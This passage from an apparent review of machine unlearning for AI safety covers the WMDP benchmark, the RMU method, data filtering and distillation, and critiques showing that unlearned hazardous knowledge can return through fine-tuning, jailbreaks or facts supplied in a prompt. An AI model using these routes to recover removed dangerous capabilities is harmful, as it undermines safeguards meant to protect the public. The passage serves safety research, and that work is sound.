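TOFU deliberately leaves out harmful behaviour, and *LUME* (2025) notes that TOFU's material is only biographical. The model also learns TOFU's facts in one short round of fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than knowledge built up from many sources during pretraining.

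### WMDP and questions that are safe to publish

Hazardous knowledge became a standard target in March 2024, when a large group from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and several universities released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) cited "Who's Harry Potter?" as a method for erasing a fictional universe, but added that nobody had proved that such methods could eliminate scientific knowledge useful for malicious purposes. Eldan and Russinovich had expressed a similar doubt about textbooks.

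Governments and AI companies were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, but most of the tests were private and covered only a few scenarios. Outside researchers couldn't use them to develop countermeasures. But publishing a list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers.

Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as its precursors or components. A question might concern one part of a cyberweapon without explaining how to build the whole weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export controls.

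The first release had 4,157 questions. The revised version of April 2024 has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

The group argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. To check the proxy, they used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Models were about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions measure knowledge closely related to that in the withheld set, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

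WMDP also changed the purpose of the forget set. In TOFU, the forget set contains every fact that the model must lose. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could use a sample of hazardous text to remove a model's knowledge of the whole field, without seeing the test questions. Their sample consisted of biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The biology papers were the ones used to write the questions, so the biology half of the experiment was a weaker test of generalisation than it might sound.

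### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It interferes with the model's internal activations so that the later layers can't process hazardous text properly. Eldan and Russinovich had to find a plausible replacement for each token, which RMU doesn't require.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Li and colleagues chose a fairly early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B, a publicly released chat model. They then picked a random direction, u, by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescaling them into a vector of length one. They kept u fixed throughout training.

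The first part of the loss pushes activations on hazardous text towards a point far along that direction:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

Here h_new(t) is the updated model's activation for token t, and c sets how far away the target is. The double bars with the square mean the squared distance between the two lists. The second part applies to ordinary text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, and holds the activations where they were in the original model:

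L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Fine-tuning minimises the two together:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

An invented example with two numbers per token shows how the two losses balance. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (1, −1) has a forget loss of 5² + 9² = 106, so training pushes it strongly toward the target. If one of the two numbers in an ordinary token's activation shifts by 0.1, the retain loss is 0.01. For Zephyr-7B, the group set α to 1,200, which turns that loss into a penalty of 12, so training strongly discourages even small changes to how the model processes ordinary text.

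Training changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. The activations on hazardous text grow very large, and the later layers process them poorly.

The first release used a more complicated method, CUT, which steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the improvement came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore uses a random direction and performs as well as CUT.

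### What RMU removed and what it damaged

WMDP questions have four options each, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The last column of the table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
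| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU did far better than the three older methods the group tried on Zephyr-7B. The best of those on biology lowered the model's biology score only to 43.8%, and it cut the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU left that score at 7.10. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

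Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its accuracy fell sharply in subjects close to the hazardous material. On MMLU's virology questions it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and on computer security from 65% to 45%. Accuracy fell by about five points in college biology and only one in college computer science. The group acknowledged that RMU had removed introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

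Li and colleagues had collected a retain set for each field, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because training on related material risked teaching the model the unlearned knowledge again. RMU only partly met Casper's standard that a model should lose the bioweapons knowledge and still pass the biology exam.

They also looked for knowledge that the model's answers might not reveal. They trained linear probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the probes did only slightly better than chance. Lynch's probes had found much more in the WHP model. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but still got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. The search used just two prompts, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general.

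The paper describes the knowledge as unrecoverable by probes, but also acknowledges that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because training changes only three layers. In an experiment with the earlier version of the method, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's performance.

Li and colleagues considered this outside their threat model, their assumption about what an attacker can do. They assumed a company that keeps its weights private. Customers might try jailbreaks or pay the company to fine-tune the model on harmful data, but the company could apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before giving customers access. Approved researchers could use the original version. But anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it after unlearning, and later challenges to RMU focused on that weakness.

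### Three goals with different standards

By spring 2024, the word "unlearning" covered three rather different aims:

| Goal | What must go | What counts as success | Who the adversary is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright ("Who's Harry Potter?") | The content of particular books | The model stops producing it and keeps its general abilities | A user who searches for a prompt that brings it back |
| Privacy (TOFU) | Facts about particular people | A test can't distinguish the model from one that never saw the facts | Someone who asks about the person, with no special attack |
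| Hazard (WMDP) | A field of dangerous knowledge, including facts outside the forget set | Near-chance accuracy on hazardous questions, with little loss elsewhere | A malicious customer who can jailbreak the model or have it fine-tuned |

An unlearning method that works for hazardous knowledge can fail for privacy. Someone worried about weapons can accept gibberish in reply to a question about a pathogen, but in a privacy case gibberish would be a clue that the model had once known something. Nobody can run TOFU's comparison with a retrained model on WMDP because, as *CBD* (2026) points out, WMDP has no such model.

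In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who include three of TOFU's authors, tested RMU and seven other methods on TOFU, the privacy test, and scored each from 0 to 1. RMU came second overall. It scored 0.47 on forgetting, above the retain model's 0.31, so it had made the model worse at these questions than if it had never seen the answers. On utility, it scored 0.61 against the retain model's 0.99. The top method, SimNPO, came much closer to the retain model on both. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

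They also evaluated the measures of unlearning themselves, using 30 models that had learned the forget set's facts and 30 that hadn't. TOFU's truth ratio was the best of 12 measures at telling the two groups apart. But it was among the worst when models were retrained on the facts, because a model could appear to have forgotten them and then recover them much faster than the retain model learned them.

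### How researchers use them now

TOFU, WMDP and MUSE have become the standard unlearning benchmarks. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) calls them the three common ones, and papers on new methods routinely report results on at least two, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. RMU has become a common baseline for new methods. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) reran it on Zephyr-7B in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* and got 28.8% on biology, 28.0% on cybersecurity and 56.9% on MMLU, close to the original results.

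Chen and colleagues think RMU's weakness is its random direction, which disturbs both harmful and harmless features. Their version first estimates which features are most active on the forget set, then concentrates the changes on those features. They report that earlier methods collapse when the retain and forget sets come from the same field, but that theirs still works.

Much of this work, including *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026), still uses Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. One advantage, noted in that paper, is that nobody fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on the forget set, so the knowledge comes from the model's general training, as it would in practice. But a method that works on a seven-billion-parameter model may not work on a much larger one that has learned far more and can infer missing facts.

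WMDP is also used to measure what models know. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the tests that AI companies run for biological risk. The benchmark probably tells them little about their newest models, since GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative. This matters less for unlearning, which aims to lower the score.

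A more serious criticism, made by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *K-Bench*, is that TOFU and MUSE check only a model's final answer, so a model can pass by declining to answer. They put invented personal data into models' weights, ran the models as agents that reason in steps and use tools, and searched everything the agents produced for the data. They tested twenty published unlearning methods that change a model's weights, and none demonstrably removed the data. One method that trained the model to refuse did resist their attempts to extract the data, but they couldn't verify that the data was gone.

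## Can unlearning remove a dangerous capability?

Li and colleagues defended RMU with the argument Casper had made for scoping, that even a jailbroken model can't reveal what it doesn't know. The argument works only if unlearning removes the knowledge from the weights and the model can't regain the capability some other way. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

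Even Li and colleagues suspected that RMU obscured knowledge more than it erased it, but the usual tests can't show whether they were right. A low WMDP score shows only that the model doesn't give the right answers. If the score recovers after more training on the same material, the model may have learned the facts again from that material. Lynch's relearning test of the WHP model had the same problem.

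Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights should look the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would if the true answer had been the other year. In symbols,

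I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When the mutual information is zero, nobody can work out the answer from the unlearned weights.

This quantity is hard to calculate for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining material doesn't contain the test answers, so if the model now gets them right, they must have stayed in its weights. If unlearning only suppressed the facts as a group, retraining on some of them should bring back the others too.

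They ran the test on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using questions about the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, the reversed loss combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retained material.

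The measure of success was the recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (unlearned model's test accuracy after retraining) ÷ (original model's test accuracy after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on knowledge from pretraining. Most of the knowledge therefore survived, though slightly less than this figure suggests, because guessing alone gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. When Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities, retraining still recovered most of the event dates. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues likewise recovered most of the capability that unlearning had supposedly removed.

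The result was different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods, but still high for RMU. This is only one dataset, but it supports the suspicion that TOFU's fine-tuned facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

A high recovery rate in this test shows that the facts were hidden, but a low rate doesn't show that they are gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as coding.

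Deeb and Roger also explain why the linear probes that found almost nothing in RMU models gave false reassurance. Probes read a model's activations and can miss information stored in its weights. People have since used hand-written jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of RMU models without fine-tuning them, although the models resist many automated jailbreaks.

### Why imitating ignorance isn't enough

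Eldan and Russinovich could only estimate their generic predictions, and errors in those estimates could explain why knowledge of Harry Potter remained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning with predictions from a model that really lacked the knowledge to be removed.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, then tried to make it unlearn Korean. They trained an "oracle" model on the English text alone and fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages matched the oracle's almost perfectly. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle did. They saw the same pattern with arithmetic, where the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

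A model can therefore behave as if it had never seen the data while its weights still make the lost ability easy to relearn. If this holds for larger models, better generic predictions wouldn't have been enough to remove Harry Potter from Llama's weights. TOFU's forget quality score can also miss this problem, because it compares a model's output probabilities with those of a model that never saw the facts. The bilingual model would do very well on such a comparison.

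### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

Even if unlearning completely removes a set of facts, the model might still be able to recover the dangerous capability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned a software exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, and one that has unlearned a way of making a dangerous chemical might find another. The pieces of knowledge that a model would combine are each harmless and useful on their own, so a developer can't remove them all without making the model much worse at legitimate work.

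Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, show how a user can reintroduce unlearned knowledge through a prompt. In their example, a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still knows the words "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe zebras and other things. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The researchers call this ununlearning, and it depends on in-context learning, the ability of language models to use new information in a prompt without any change to their weights.

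This objection applies even to a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, which approximate unlearning is meant to imitate. A better unlearning algorithm therefore can't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits too.

Deciding what to remove is difficult for the same reason. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can delete a particular paper on virus design from the training data, but can't delete a general idea such as how to make a toxic molecule. If the developer removes too little, the model can still work out the rest, much as a model retrained without a phone number might still generate it from other numbers it knows. Removing too much takes away things the developer wanted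 to keep. Even a harmless answer can help someone do harm, and no change to the model can prevent that.

These three papers rely mainly on reasoning and examples, so they establish that capabilities can come back but not how often or how easily. The tiger example also assumes a user who already knows what a tiger is. Someone who has to supply the hazardous knowledge gains less from the model than someone who can ask for it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about models with search tools in *Deep Ignorance*, since a person could use the same tool without the model. This is a good reply when the missing piece is one easily found fact, but a weaker one when the model can find dozens of scattered papers and combine them in ways a novice couldn't.

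### What a company can control

The reply to the first objection depends on who holds the weights. If a company keeps them private, outsiders can't retrain the model as Deeb and Roger did. They can fine-tune it only through the company's service, and the company can repeat the unlearning afterwards, as Li and colleagues proposed. The company can also screen prompts and answers, which covers some of the cases Shumailov's group worried about.

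Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be enough for safety, even if the information isn't completely removed. But they caution that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks, because nobody can try them all. Evidence that the information is gone would give firmer assurance.

Unlearning could still be useful as one safeguard among several. Li and colleagues presented it as part of a larger solution from the start. Bogen and colleagues expect limited benefits from it, though they doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance. But safeguards can interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the data to remove.

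None of this helps much once a company has published the weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model and run it without filters, and the company can't recall the copies. For open-weight models, the more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out in the first place.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering leaves unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper had named this as the other main way to limit a model's scope. In 2025, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a large test of it, led by Casper and Kyle O'Brien.

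O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of the data contained fewer than two of these terms per document and stayed in. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then review the remaining documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

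They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. This makes the original results for RMU harder to interpret, because RMU left Zephyr-7B well below that score. RMU may have disrupted the model's ability to handle the questions as well as its knowledge of the answers.

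The group therefore made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The group found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering's main advantage appeared when the group tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the hazardous material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, as RMU does. It quickly stopped working even when the group fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

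O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many. An attacker who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think assembling good training material may be harder, since even WMDP's relatively harmless material was expensive to make. But nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

The experiment also supports the ununlearning objection. The group had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so filtering didn't stop them from using information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models more resistant to supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness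 by offering a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

These models were much weaker than leading ones, and the questions tested facts, not the ability to carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack.

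By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that before the release Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

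Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released version could still exploit most of the flaws. One likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Barez's group described this problem, and it may make cyberattack skills harder to filter out than specialised biology. Another possible reason is that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so filtering the later training couldn't remove knowledge already in K3.

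### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering the training data can't help a model that already exists unless its developer retrains it from scratch. Lee and colleagues propose a way to get a similar result with less compute, using distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the predictions of another (the teacher). If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student should learn what appears in the teacher's predictions without acquiring any knowledge the teacher retains but no longer expresses.

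In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, students distilled from unlearned models relearned the missing ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher's unlearning had been poor, as with RMU on arithmetic.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

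θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength, and α sets how much of the original to replace. The student is identical to the teacher when α is 0 and keeps none of the teacher's weights when α and β are both 1. Distillation then restores the abilities the developer wants to keep. More damage generally makes relearning harder but takes more computing to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires deciding about all of it.

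The results on hazardous knowledge were more modest. The group applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with α at 0.25. It made knowledge of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material harder to relearn, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to pretrain the model. Large developers could afford far more training, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little cost. Distillation probably wouldn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt, though, because even O'Brien's filtered models could do that.
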